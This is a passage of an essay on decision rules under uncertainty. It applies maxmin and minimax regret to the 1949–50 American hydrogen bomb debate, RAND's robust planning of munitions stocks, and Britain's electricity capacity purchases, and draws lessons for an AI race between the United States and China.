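Neither country has to give up any of its lead to adopt these measures, which probably explains why officials who reject a slowdown can support them. A warning system could keep either country from mistaking an accident for an attack. It would not reveal whether the other side was secretly racing, so it does little about scenario A.

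In the same essay, Amodei outlines legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI. In Thiessen's argument, this process makes a lead permanent. If the limits applied only to American companies, a Chinese company that didn't follow them might permanently overtake the Americans. Neither country could gain a lead this way if the limits applied in both and both complied.

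Compliance would be hard to check from outside, because a lab could keep its fastest work internal. Amodei thinks evaluators inside the companies are the key to verifying any promise to slow down. An agreement with China would probably require Chinese labs to admit such evaluators too, or to accept another form of inspection that both governments trusted.

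## The American decision to build the hydrogen bomb

Between October 1949 and January 1950, the United States government decided whether to try to build a hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, ending the American monopoly. As in today's argument about China, much depended on what a rival would do if the United States held back. Nobody involved formally applied maxmin or minimax regret, and Savage did not propose the regret rule until 1951. But they recorded their reasons in enough detail to work out what assumptions each rule would have required.

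### The advisers' objections

The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, asked its scientific advisers about the new bomb, which they called the "Super". The General Advisory Committee (1949) met on 29 and 30 October under its chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer. None of the eight members present endorsed a high-priority programme to build the bomb.

They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They were alarmed that its power would have no upper limit. Once a design worked, its makers could add more deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, until the bomb was too big to deliver. Six members, including Oppenheimer, wrote in a majority annex that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it.

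The majority also argued that American work on the hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with hydrogen bombs. The committee wanted more effort on atomic weapons for battlefield use, so it was proposing restraint only on the hydrogen bomb.

It was less clear how long the restraint should last. At the 1954 hearing on his security clearance, Oppenheimer testified that the opposition could not have been "unqualified and permanent". According to *Time*'s *The Oppenheimer Case*, his questioner then pointed to the sentence about never producing the bomb, and Oppenheimer agreed that the annex opposed the programme itself, not just a crash effort.

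### The case for building

The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two over the hydrogen bomb, as its memorandum to Truman (1949), printed in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, shows. The chairman, David Lilienthal, and two colleagues recommended against building the bomb at that time. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls on weapons of mass destruction, and to build the bomb if that approach failed and the military agreed. Dean objected that publicly renouncing the bomb would give the Soviet Union a "potential monopoly".

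The physicist Edward Teller had been the hydrogen bomb's leading advocate for years. According to *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (York, 1975), the advocates thought the Soviet Union would eventually build one, so holding back would make the United States a second-class power at best and amount to surrender at worst. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the bomb if the United States did not, and added that American restraint would not stop anyone else from developing it.

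Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, disputed that atomic bombs would be enough. He told Truman that it would take about 143 of them to match one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles. He argued that an attacker could use half a dozen Supers on industrial areas, freeing hundreds of atomic bombs to hit air and sea bases, and that the victim might have little left to retaliate with. The advisers didn't address this argument in their annexes. They compared the damage each kind of bomb could do in a reprisal but assumed that the American bombs would survive the first attack.

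In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) argued that the United States must be as completely armed as any possible enemy. He doubted that "a government of atheists" would hold back on moral grounds.

Most participants thought the Soviet Union could build the bomb, but they disagreed about how soon. The advisers considered it "by no means certain" that the Russians would produce one within a decade. All five commissioners, including the three who opposed building it, accepted that the Russians could probably do it in about the same time as the Americans. Strauss put the development time at perhaps two years and warned that a Soviet project might already be well along. McMahon thought Stalin might have the weapon in three years or even less.

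Truman gave the question to a special committee of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson. Gordon Arneson said in an interview for *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that he drafted the paper on which they based their recommendation. Acheson had helped design the American plan for international control of atomic energy, and he deplored the need to go ahead. But he thought it would be a tremendous blow to American foreign policy if the Russians got the hydrogen bomb first, and he asked, "How can you expect a paranoid adversary to disarm by example?" In a 1989 oral history, Arneson said that he and his State Department colleagues had seen no real choice, since the Russians would certainly build the bomb if the United States did not.

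On 31 January 1950, Truman announced in his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* that work on all atomic weapons would continue, "including the so-called hydrogen or superbomb". His letter to Lilienthal that day, now in the *Papers of Harry S Truman*, was narrower. In it, he told the commission to find out whether the weapon was technically feasible, and left the commission and the Defense Department to decide the scale and pace of the work.

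The advisers had already pointed out that the only way to be sure a design worked was to build one and explode it, so a programme to determine feasibility was not clearly a middle option between building and holding back. The special committee also saw this difficulty. In its report, which the National Security Council's *NSC 68* quotes, it asked whether such a programme would prejudge the more fundamental decisions that came later.

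### What each rule would have needed to assume

Someone in Acheson's position might have preferred that nobody had the bomb, but feared a Soviet monopoly most. The illustrative payoffs below represent those preferences.

| Option | Soviet Union succeeds | Soviet Union does not succeed | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 40 (both have it) | 80 (only the United States has it) | 40 | 20 |
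| Hold back | 0 (only the Soviet Union has it) | 100 (nobody has it) | 0 | 40 |

Both rules favour building here, but for different reasons. Maxmin favours it whenever a Soviet monopoly is worse than either result of building. Minimax regret favours it only if the loss from creating a weapon that nobody else would have had (100 − 80 = 20) is smaller than the loss from letting the Soviet Union have the bomb alone (40 − 0 = 40).

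Most of the participants would not have needed either rule, because they saw one option as dominant. The advocates of building the bomb thought the United States would be better off with it whether or not the Russians had it. The National Security Council, for example, expected that getting it first would let the United States put more pressure on the Soviet Union. The majority of the advisers favored holding back, because they believed that the bomb would damage America's standing in the world and add little to its security even if the Russians built one. No decision rule could have settled this disagreement about the payoffs.

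The recorded arguments differ in kind. The Joint Chiefs called a Soviet monopoly "intolerable", which is a claim about the worst outcome. Dean objected to giving away a lead. McMahon made both arguments in his letter. He wrote that catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Russians got the bomb first, which is about the worst outcome, and that the United States would have a chance of saving itself if it got the bomb first. The difference between these two results is the regret of holding back.

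Opponents of the bomb feared a different worst outcome, a war fought with weapons of unlimited power. In its memorandum of 9 November, the commission warned that perhaps ten Supers might pollute the atmosphere to a dangerous extent. If so, a world in which both countries had the bomb could be as bad as a Soviet monopoly, and maxmin would no longer favour building it. Sixteen days later, Strauss reported that new studies had found it would take many hundreds.

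Henry Smyth, one of the commissioners who opposed building the bomb, thought a decision to hold back would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. The table omits this difference. How much it matters depends on how far behind the United States would have been by the time it decided to build.

### York's comparison

Herbert York, a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, tried to estimate this in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* and then in his book *The Advisors* (1976). He compared what happened with two hypothetical cases in which Truman followed the advisers' advice and the Soviet Union ignored the American restraint.

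| | What happened | York's worst plausible case | York's most probable case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American test of a true hydrogen bomb | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| First Soviet test of one | November 1955 | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 |
| American lead | 3 years | Between 2 months ahead and 5 months behind | Roughly 1 to 3 years |

Both cases depend on a Soviet test in August 1953. That bomb yielded a few hundred kilotons and got part of its energy from fusion, but it did not use the later design, in which a small atomic explosion could ignite a fusion explosion of any size. York assumed the Americans would have detected the fusion at once and begun a crash programme. At the pace of the real programme, they would have tested a hydrogen bomb by about April 1956. York thought they might have been quicker, because computers had improved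 greatly since 1950 and smaller experiments would have continued.

In the case York thought most probable, the Soviet programme is slower too. The American test of November 1952 showed Soviet scientists that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues about how it worked. York thought they would probably have needed some years longer without that test.

York concluded that the United States would have lost almost no security if it had held back. Even a Soviet lead of a few months would have meant little, because it usually takes several years to get from a first test to a large stock of weapons, and the United States had more capacity to produce them. It also had its atomic bombs, including a 500-kiloton design tested in November 1952. York called the common belief that restraint would have led to disaster "almost surely wrong". Arms Control Wonk's *The Advisors*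 (2011) quotes the preface to his book, where he argues that American policies drove the arms race substantially faster than the country's security required.

If York is right, holding back should have a higher payoff in the scenario where the Soviet Union succeeds. If that payoff is 35 instead of 0, the largest regret of holding back falls from 40 to 5, so under minimax regret the country holds back. Under maxmin it still builds, because 35 is less than 40, and it would do so as long as coming second involved any loss, however small.

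York's most probable case also implies that Soviet success depended partly on what the Americans did, which is a problem for the columns. Suppose we add a scenario in which the Soviet Union succeeds only because American tests show it is possible. In that scenario, building is worth 40 and holding back is worth 100, so building has a regret of 60. Under minimax regret, the United States would then hold back even if a Soviet monopoly were still worth 0.

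### What hindsight can settle

York's worst plausible case uses the date of the actual Soviet test, which nobody in Washington knew in 1950. If the Soviet Union had needed only two years from Strauss's letter, it would have had the bomb in November 1951. If the United States had started work only when it detected that test, and had then taken the 33 months it actually took from Truman's order to the first explosion, it would have had the bomb in August 1954. A lead of nearly three years might have been long enough for the Soviet Union to build up a stock of weapons. Since both rules depend on the extreme scenarios, a cautious official in 1950 would have had good reason to include this one. York's dates therefore show that the danger turned out to be smaller than Strauss feared, but not that building the bomb was unreasonable.

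The American dates are uncertain too. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam thought of the successful design in 1951, during the last calculations for an experiment that the United States had added to its test programme in response to the first Soviet atomic bomb. York assumed that someone would have found the design about as quickly after 1953. Better computers make that plausible, but it is harder to predict when someone will invent something than when a construction project will be finished.

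York also measured security mainly by the balance of weapons. Dean had worried that renouncing the bomb might shake the confidence of America's friends in Western Europe, and Acheson was concerned about foreign policy as a whole. A five-month lag could have had political effects even if it had no military importance.

York saw a small chance, much less than even, that restraint would have delayed the bomb until Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power. Both were more interested in arms control than their predecessors, and York thought the possible benefit was worth some risk. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Sakharov's view makes York's hopeful case less likely, but it does not affect his worst plausible case, which already assumes that the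 Soviet Union ignores the restraint.

Hindsight is most useful for correcting estimates that people made at the time. Nearly everyone had assumed that the Soviet Union could build the hydrogen bomb, and it did so about six years after the debate began. Hindsight is much less informative about a Soviet monopoly, because there never was one. Nobody can observe whether Stalin would have used a monopoly to threaten Western Europe, or whether American atomic bombs would have deterred him.

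### An agreement not to test

Besides building the hydrogen bomb or holding back alone, the United States could seek an agreement with other countries. Fermi and Rabi, who signed the advisers' minority annex, wanted Truman to invite them to pledge not to develop or build such weapons. The two thought it "highly probable" that the United States could detect a test that broke the pledge, even without inspectors. At the 1954 hearing, Fermi recalled his view that "one should try to outlaw the thing before it was born" (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). In 1952, Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, urged the government to postpone its first hydrogen bomb test and seek an agreement banning such tests, but the government went ahead.

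A ban on testing had an advantage over earlier plans for controlling atomic weapons because it did not seem to require inspections inside the Soviet Union. According to Arneson, the earlier plans failed because the Soviet Union refused such inspections. He called the Soviet alternative, a ban with no inspection, "utterly ridiculous". That was a reasonable view of atomic bombs, which a country could make in secret once it had a working design. But no country could rely on a hydrogen bomb it had never tested, and the commission believed it could detect the first Soviet test from a distance.

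McMahon rejected any "mere paper pledge". He had heard that distant instruments would not detect the traces of fusion, though York's account of the 1953 test suggests that they could. His stronger objection was that a country could prepare in secret up to the test, and by then it might be too far ahead to catch. To limit that danger, the United States would have had to continue its theoretical work while the agreement was in force.

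Adding the proposal as an option changes the choice under minimax regret, provided the analyst also adds a scenario in which the Soviet Union would hold back under an agreement but not without one. In the table, the proposal has no advantage over holding back unilaterally if the Soviet Union builds the bomb regardless.

| Option | Soviet Union builds regardless | Soviet Union cannot build it | Soviet Union would keep an agreement | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
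|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 40 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Hold back alone | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Propose a test ban | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 40 |

If proposing a ban is not an option, building has a largest regret of 20, and a country using minimax regret builds. Adding that option raises the largest regret of building to 60, and the country proposes the ban instead. Under maxmin utility, the country builds in either case.

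Acheson and Arneson would probably have dropped the third scenario, since they thought Stalin would never make a deal worth having. Without that scenario, the proposal is no better than holding back alone, and the country builds the bomb under both minimax regret and maxmin utility. The choice under minimax regret therefore depends on a yes-or-no judgement about whether Stalin might have made such a deal, and the government had little evidence on that question.

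The United States could have asked the Soviet Union about an alternative before deciding to build the hydrogen bomb. McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, wrote in *The New York Review of Books* that neither government ever asked the other, and he believed that they may have missed a great opportunity for arms control. Dean and Strauss, the two commissioners most willing to build the bomb, had recommended asking Moscow in secret first. Strauss dropped the suggestion when he wrote to Truman on his own behalf two weeks later.

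## Robust planning of weapons stocks at RAND

The officials who argued about the hydrogen bomb considered only a few possible futures, and defence analysts later often planned for just one. *Lessons from RAND's Work on Planning Under Uncertainty for National Security* (Davis, 2012) describes how analysts at RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the military, moved away from planning this way. They listed several possible wars, such as one with North Korea. They went further by recognising that each war could happen in countless ways, with different warning times, forces, weather and enemy aims. Analysts could also be wrong about how wars work in general, so the model itself was uncertain.

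Surprises are common even when each one is unlikely. Davis's examples include the fall of the shah of Iran, the break-up of the Soviet Union and the attacks of 11 September 2001. If 20 independent shocks each have a 5 percent chance of happening, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. Nobody can prepare in detail for all 20, so Davis recommends hedges that help with many of them, such as reserve forces and research.

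Loeb (2005), in a dissertation at RAND's graduate school, criticised the military's method for deciding how many precision-guided munitions to buy. Planners predicted demand from a few specific scenarios and did not treat cost as an integral factor, so they could not easily see how much worse a cheaper stock would perform in other wars. Brooks, Bankes and Bennett had tried an alternative in *Weapon Mix and Exploratory Analysis* (1997), which explored uncertainty about how reliable the weapons were, how often aircraft could fly and when forces would arrive.

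### How Robust Decision Making works

Around 2000, Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a method called Robust Decision Making. Its aim, according to Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, is to improve decisions, not predictions. The analysts work through five steps:

1. List the options, the uncertainties and the measures of success, and choose a model that connects them.
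2. Run the model for every option in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. Score each option in each future.
4. Search the results for the conditions under which an option fails.
5. Revise the options or add new ones, and repeat.

In step 2 the analysts vary all the uncertain inputs together, because two changes can alter a decision together when neither would alone. In the original racing table, for example, a country using minimax regret still races if either the value of loss of control changes from 0 to −15 or the value of settling in scenario A changes from 20 to 30. If both change, it settles, because the largest regret is then 75 for racing and 70 for settling.

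Step 4 can reduce thousands of results to a few conditions that officials can discuss. In Davis's example of a water-management plan, three quarters of the futures in which the plan did poorly fell into two groups. In one, the population grew quickly and people voluntarily saved little water. In the other, the population grew slowly and people voluntarily saved a lot, so the plan cost more than it needed to.

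### Small regret in most futures

Regret usually enters at step 3. A 2003 book by Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, quoted in Mogensen and Thorstad's *Tough enough?* (2020), defines a robust strategy as "one with small regret over a wide range of plausible futures". In a 2006 paper, Lempert and colleagues likewise looked for strategies that perform well compared with the alternatives. Planners can measure regret as the shortfall from the best achievable result, either in absolute terms or as a fraction of that result. They also have to decide how much regret counts as small.

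This differs from strict minimax regret, which British electricity planners have used. Suppose a planner compares two stocks of weapons in 100 simulated futures. Stock A is mostly cheap short-range bombs and is better by 20 in 90 of the futures. Stock B has more long-range missiles and is better by 60 in the other 10, where the enemy has strong air defences. Stock A therefore has a regret of 60 in 10 futures, and stock B has a regret of 20 in 90.

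| Largest regret that counts as small | Futures in which A passes | Futures in which B passes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | A |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | A |
| 20 | 90 | 100 | B |
| 60 | 100 | 100 | Tie |

Under minimax regret, the planner chooses B. With a limit of 10, the planner chooses A, and would still choose it if its regret in the 10 bad futures were 6,000. A planner who lowered the limit until only one option passed in every future would choose the option that minimax regret selects.

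The number of passes also depends on which futures the analyst simulates. If 60 of the 100 had strong air defences, B would win with a limit of 10, but the minimax regret choice would stay the same. Mogensen and Thorstad argue that counting futures looks like assigning them equal probabilities, which the method was supposed to avoid. A planner who counted probability distributions instead could reply that none of them has to be the correct one. A planner who counts futures can't give that reply, because exactly one of the futures will happen.

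Lempert and colleagues could answer that the count is not meant to settle the decision. They wrote in 2006 that their method "does not determine the best strategy" and instead reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for officials to consider. That is a fair defence of the search for failures, but officials still need a way to choose once they have seen the trade-offs.

### The munitions study

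Lempert, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty*, applied the method to the mix of bombs and missiles that American aircraft carry. They combined a fast model that assigns weapons to targets with a program that generates and explores many thousands of possible futures, each a series of military campaigns over twenty years.

The RAND researchers started with a broad range of strategies, then looked for more robust ones and tested those against many futures. The robust strategy they found depended on both the mix of weapons and the rules for replacing weapons after each campaign. For example, suppose a country has 1,000 long-range missiles and 4,000 cheap bombs, and uses 800 of the missiles in its first campaign. One rule might restore the original mix, even if new missiles take years to arrive. Another might spend the same money on whatever factories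 can deliver soonest. The country would enter its second campaign with very different stocks under the two rules.

Lempert and colleagues describe looking for scenarios in which strategies "do and do not meet their goals". This suggests that they scored strategies against a target instead of by regret, although a planner could also define the goal as keeping regret below a limit. Either way, the study doesn't apply minimax regret, because they judged the strategy robust over a wide range of futures and did not select it for having the smallest maximum regret.

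Lempert and colleagues examined a strategy called "Big+Deter-Mixed" in a "Moderate" and an "Extreme" scenario to show where strategies were vulnerable. They presented the exercise as a proof of concept. It shows that analysts can use the method on a real procurement problem, but not that the military would have fought better with the recommended stock.

### Whether "good enough" is a rational standard

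Robust satisficing means choosing an option that is good enough across many futures or many probability distributions. Mogensen and Thorstad ask whether this is a rational rule. They think the methods are too new to judge this by their track record, especially since the effects of long-term policies take decades to appear.

Robust planning is attractive mainly because a plan based on one best guess could be disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence allows. Mogensen and Thorstad extend this criticism of relying on a single probability distribution to maxmin expected utility, which judges each plan only by the most pessimistic distribution, even if a different plan does better under many others.

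They compare the rule to a voting system in which each distribution is a voter. If a planner chose the option that is best under the most distributions, similar options could split the vote. Suppose 60 percent of the voters prefer a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40 percent prefer a tax alone. If the planner lists two versions of the subsidy and the 60 percent divide evenly between them, the tax alone wins. Letting voters approve every option they find acceptable avoids this, and robust satisficing works in a similar way.

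However, this works only if adding an option doesn't change what counts as acceptable, and it can when acceptability is judged by regret. Suppose the country in the racing example treats a regret of 10 or less as good enough. In the original table, racing is good enough in A and B, and settling is good enough in B and C, so they tie. If an international ban becomes available, the regret of settling in C rises from 0 to 30. Settling is then good enough only in B, so the country races, whereas under minimax regret the same ban moved it from racing to settling.

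Mogensen and Thorstad therefore prefer a fixed threshold, such as a minimum level of national income. Lempert, Popper and Bankes had defended regret, arguing that officials want strategies that will not look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives. Mogensen and Thorstad think it matters more that the assessment of a strategy does not change because of options that were not chosen. They add that a runaway greenhouse effect that nobody could have prevented would be a catastrophe but would have zero regret.

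With a fixed threshold, a scenario in which catastrophe is unavoidable need not distort the choice, because every option fails in it. But the choice can depend heavily on the threshold. If the country counts the three scenarios in the racing table equally, it settles with a threshold of 15, is indifferent at 30, settles at 55 and races at 70. Someone who wants a particular result could probably find a threshold that gives it.

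A planner could also choose an option that does worse in every future than another option that meets the threshold in just as many futures. Removing dominated options first solves this. Mogensen and Thorstad think a bigger obstacle is that many voting systems use no threshold, and any of them might turn out to be better. They reach no firm verdict.

### Asking how wrong an estimate can be

Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled (2019), in *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty*, use a different method, called info-gap analysis. A government starts with its best estimates of how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. It also sets the lowest expected utility it will accept, *R*. The robustness of a defence budget *x* is then

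α(*x*) = the largest error α in the estimates for which the expected utility of *x* is still at least *R*, whatever the actual probabilities within that error

The government chooses the budget with the largest α. Maxmin expected utility reverses this by fixing the range of probabilities and choosing the budget with the highest guaranteed result. Under both rules, adding an option cannot change how two existing budgets compare.

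Ben-Gad and colleagues consider a choice between large traditional forces and high-technology ones with precision weapons and satellites. They assume that shifting money towards high technology lowers the average damage from an attack but makes extreme damage more likely.

Suppose a high-technology force is worth 100 if there is no massive invasion and 0 if there is, while a traditional force is worth 90 without an invasion and 60 with one. The government's best estimate is a 5 percent chance of invasion, which gives the high-technology force an expected value of 95 and the traditional force 88.5. If the government needs an expected value of at least 80, the high-technology force is adequate up to a 20 percent chance of invasion. The traditional force is adequate up to 33 percent, so the government chooses it. If the government needs at least 90, only the high-technology force is adequate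 at the estimated 5 percent.

Ben-Gad and colleagues conclude that robust satisficing will usually be preferable to maximising expected utility when estimates of the threat are very unreliable. They also find that a government that wants robustness should spend more on some types of defence and less on others. Because the risk figures are hypothetical, these results show how the method can change a budget but don't establish how much any country should spend.

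The model improves on a payoff table with fixed scenarios by letting defence spending change the chance of attack. But Ben-Gad and colleagues assume that more spending of either kind always makes an attack less likely. That would be a poor assumption for an AI race in which a country's progress might provoke sabotage or war. The method also requires a starting estimate, and if several quantities are uncertain, the government has to decide how to compare errors in one with errors in another.

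### What would carry over to AI

*Air Force Capability Development Planning* (Leftwich, Knopman et al., 2019), a RAND report, recommended Robust Decision Making for the US Air Force's long-term investments. Participants at a workshop with Air Force staff identified the availability and quality of models as an obstacle. The report therefore proposed starting with a mostly qualitative trial, lasting 8 to 12 months, that could cover AI and quantum computing without sophisticated models of either. Analysts would compare investments with the status quo or another baseline and show officials the trade-offs without recommending a single answer.

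Even a simple model can show which assumptions matter. In the racing table, let *x* be the payoff from settling in A and *y* the payoff from racing in C. The earlier condition for racing under minimax regret then becomes

*y* > *x* − 40

Suppose a computer draws *x* uniformly from 0 to 60 and *y* uniformly from −100 to 20. The country races in 25 percent of the draws. If the range for *y* is instead −20 to 20, the country races in 67 percent. The percentages mostly reflect the ranges the analyst picked, but the boundary between racing and settling is the same in both runs. A government could ignore the percentages and use the boundary to see what it would have to believe to race.

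Simulations of AI outcomes would be much harder to trust than simulations of munitions, because an air force can test how often a bomb hits its target, but nobody can run a similar test of what an AI lead would bring. Davis warns that reasoning well about a system at one level of detail requires a reasonable understanding of at least the next level down. Analysts can run the same options through several models of the race and treat the choice of model as another uncertainty. But if all the models share a false assumption, such as that a small lead guarantees victory, their agreement will be misleading.

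The range of ways a rival might behave is also harder to narrow down in an AI race. One RAND combat simulation included two kinds of enemy, one that used its forces as well as possible and one that followed its military doctrine. Governments have no comparable record of how a rival behaves when it expects an AI lead to be decisive.

The finding about restocking suggests that the options a country compares could include rules for responding to later events, such as the earlier idea of slowing down now and speeding up if China begins to close the gap. The comparison with munitions is limited, though, because a country that runs short of missiles in one campaign can buy more before the next, but it may have no second chance if it loses control of AI or a rival gains a decisive lead. The rule would have to take effect before either happened.

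## Buying electricity capacity by least worst regret in Britain

Since 2014, Britain's electricity system operator has used minimax regret to advise the government on how much generating capacity to buy. British energy planners call the rule least worst regret. The operator publishes its data, and a Panel of Technical Experts reviews the analysis every year, so outsiders can check what determined each recommendation. Outsiders can rarely do this for decisions about weapons or AI.

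The operator was part of National Grid until the National Energy System Operator (NESO) replaced it. Each year the operator recommends targets for the Capacity Market, which pays power stations and other suppliers to be available when electricity is short. A minister sets the final targets. The main auction takes place about four years before the winter it covers, and a smaller one about a year before.

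### The price of a blackout and of spare plant

For each scenario and each amount of capacity, the operator adds two costs. Anderson and Zachary give the formula with the prices from the operator's 2015 report:

cost = £17,000 × expected shortage in megawatt-hours + £49,000 × capacity in megawatts

The first price is the value of lost load, a survey-based estimate of what a megawatt-hour is worth to consumers who are cut off. The second is the yearly cost of adding a megawatt of capacity. Buying too little capacity raises the first term, and buying too much raises the second.

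An extra megawatt of capacity supplies one more megawatt-hour for every hour of shortage. It is therefore worth its £49,000 if the country would otherwise expect at least 49,000/17,000, or about 2.9, hours of shortage a year. British law sets a standard of three hours a year. Panel of Technical Experts (2017) explains that this is a long-run average, not a limit on any one year.

A shortage in this sense begins when the operator has to take emergency steps, such as telling generators to run at maximum output, even if there is no blackout. The Panel of Technical Experts (2015) objected to valuing every shortage at a single price, because these steps cost much less than cutting people off. The panel's *Final Report on National Grid's Electricity Capacity Report* (2016) cited work suggesting that a more realistic price could reduce the amount of capacity bought by about 0.5 gigawatts.

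### The 2016 decision

*Methods for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Kvekvetsia, 2016) reproduces a simplified table that National Grid published for the winter of 2017/18. It covers four amounts of capacity under four scenarios: a warm winter, a base case, a cold winter, and one in which 2.8 GW of promised capacity is not delivered. Each cell below gives the cost in millions of pounds, with the regret in brackets.

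| Capacity bought | Warm winter | Base case | Cold winter | Non-delivery | Highest cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 GW | 2,558 (0) | 2,734 (83) | 2,950 (245) | 3,863 (1,075) | 3,863 | 1,075 |
| 52.8 GW | 2,598 (40) | 2,651 (0) | 2,727 (22) | 3,050 (262) | 3,050 | 262 |
| 53.8 GW | 2,640 (82) | 2,664 (13) | 2,705 (0) | 2,871 (83) | 2,871 | 83 |
| 55.6 GW | 2,725 (167) | 2,730 (79) | 2,739 (34) | 2,788 (0) | 2,788 | 167 |

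The price of capacity implies that the totals are in millions of pounds. At £49 million per gigawatt, 55.6 GW costs £2,724 million, almost exactly the total given for a warm winter, when shortages would be negligible.

Minimax regret selects 53.8 GW, the amount National Grid recommended. Minimax cost selects 55.6 GW, because non-delivery is the most expensive scenario however much capacity Britain buys, and 55.6 GW is the cheapest choice in that scenario. The extra 1.8 GW would cost about £88 million a year.

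Buying too little is much more expensive than buying too much. A country that buys 51 GW when it needs 55.6 GW loses £1,075 million, while the opposite mistake loses it £167 million. The rule therefore selects a gigawatt more than the 52.8 GW that would be best in the base case. In that case, the extra gigawatt cuts expected shortages by more than half, to well below what the legal standard allows.

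Kvekvetsia, a consultant at NERA, warned that the rule could lead to "gold plating", since an unlikely scenario can raise the amount bought. But his figures partly support the 2016 choice of 53.8 GW. If the other three scenarios are equally likely, 53.8 GW has the lowest expected cost of the four amounts as long as the probability of non-delivery is between about 6 and 42 percent. So a planner who could say only that non-delivery was a serious possibility would have had good reason to buy that amount.

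### Why two scenarios settle the answer

At 53.8 GW, the regret is 82 in a warm winter and 83 under non-delivery. Deleting the other two scenarios would not change the choice. The rule would select 52.8 GW without the non-delivery scenario and 55.6 GW without the warm winter. In the latter case, the maximum regret would be 79, compared with 83 at 53.8 GW.

Two scenarios also determined the best mix of racing and settling. Anderson and Zachary show more generally that if a planner chooses *n* continuous quantities, at most *n* + 1 scenarios determine the answer, provided the best answer is unique and the costs or regrets have no separate dips. With one quantity, buying slightly more or slightly less than the best amount must raise the largest regret. One scenario can account for the first increase and another for the second, so the rest are unnecessary. The limit does not hold for a choice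 between whole projects. In one of their examples, with three projects and five scenarios, removing any one scenario changes the decision.

They tested the result on the operator's 2015 report, which covered the winter of 2019/20. The operator had prepared five main scenarios and 14 variations on them. Applying least worst regret to only the two most extreme of the 19 gave a purchase of 47.8 GW, and adding the other 17 did not change that figure.

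The same data allow a more exact account of how the extremes combine. In every scenario, expected shortages fall roughly exponentially as capacity rises, at a rate λ. The scenarios differ mainly in how much capacity they require, so regret depends only on *d*, the amount bought minus the amount that would have been best. If *K* is the price of a gigawatt, then

regret = (*K*/λ)(e^(−λ*d*) − 1 + λ*d*)

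Let *L* be the best amount in the least demanding scenario, and let *G* be the gap between that and the best amount in the most demanding one. Setting the two regrets equal gives the purchase:

*x* = *L* + (1/λ) ln[(e^(λ*G*) − 1)/(λ*G*)]

In the 2016 table, each extra gigawatt roughly halves the expected shortage under non-delivery, which makes λ about 0.67. With *L* = 51 and *G* = 4.6, the formula gives a purchase within 0.1 GW of the 53.8 GW that National Grid recommended. Of the two extremes, non-delivery has more influence on the result. The purchase would rise by about 0.7 GW if the non-delivery scenario required 1 GW more, but would fall by only about 0.3 GW if the warm winter required 1 GW less.

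### Choosing scenarios instead of probabilities

The operator does not have to say how likely non-delivery is, but it has to decide whether to include it as a scenario. That decision determines whether non-delivery has its full effect on the answer or none. Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025), in *CSNP*, a University of Edinburgh note for NESO, therefore call the rule's objectivity "illusory". The country in the racing example faced the same problem when adding a war scenario switched its choice to settling.

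To measure the effect, the 2016 panel took National Grid's calculation for 2020/21, which included scenarios where up to 2.3 GW of capacity failed to appear. It multiplied the regrets in those non-delivery scenarios by weights below one, with lower weights for milder cases.

| Weight on the worst non-delivery case | Capacity to buy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (all cases at full weight) | 49.5 GW | |
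| 50% | 48.9 GW | 0.6 GW |
| 33% | 48.6 GW | 0.9 GW |
| 20% or 25% | 48.5 GW | 1.0 GW |
| 15% | 48.1 GW | 1.4 GW |
| 0% (no non-delivery cases) | 48.1 GW | 1.4 GW |

At the formula's price, 1.4 GW costs about £69 million a year. By contrast, removing the operator's four broad scenarios for the future of energy lowered the purchase by only 0.2 GW.

National Grid's academic advisers, Amy Wilson and Stan Zachary, later found that adding very extreme scenarios with low probabilities would make little difference. The 2017 panel replied that it had asked how much weight to give the extremes already on the list, which this finding did not address. Anderson and Zachary report that the panel was still concerned in 2021 about how extreme the two deciding scenarios were.

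Later figures suggest that it was reasonable for the operator to plan for a shortfall of about 2 GW. Panel of Technical Experts (2026) reports that an average of 1.8 GW dropped out between the four-year and one-year auctions over the last five years, and 2.1 GW over the last three. These figures come from a different period and do not measure exactly what the 2016 scenarios described.

### False positives in network planning

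The operator also used least worst regret to recommend new power lines. The energy regulator, Ofgem, objected to one of the scenarios it used, "Gone Green", which assumed rapid growth in renewable energy and so would require more transmission. In a letter of December 2015, which Kvekvetsia quotes, Ofgem called the scenario "overly optimistic" and warned that combining it with least worst regret could lead to inefficient plans. In September 2016 Ofgem asked the operator to reconsider its method. Ofgem worried about false positives, meaning recommendations to build lines too early or to build lines that would be little used.

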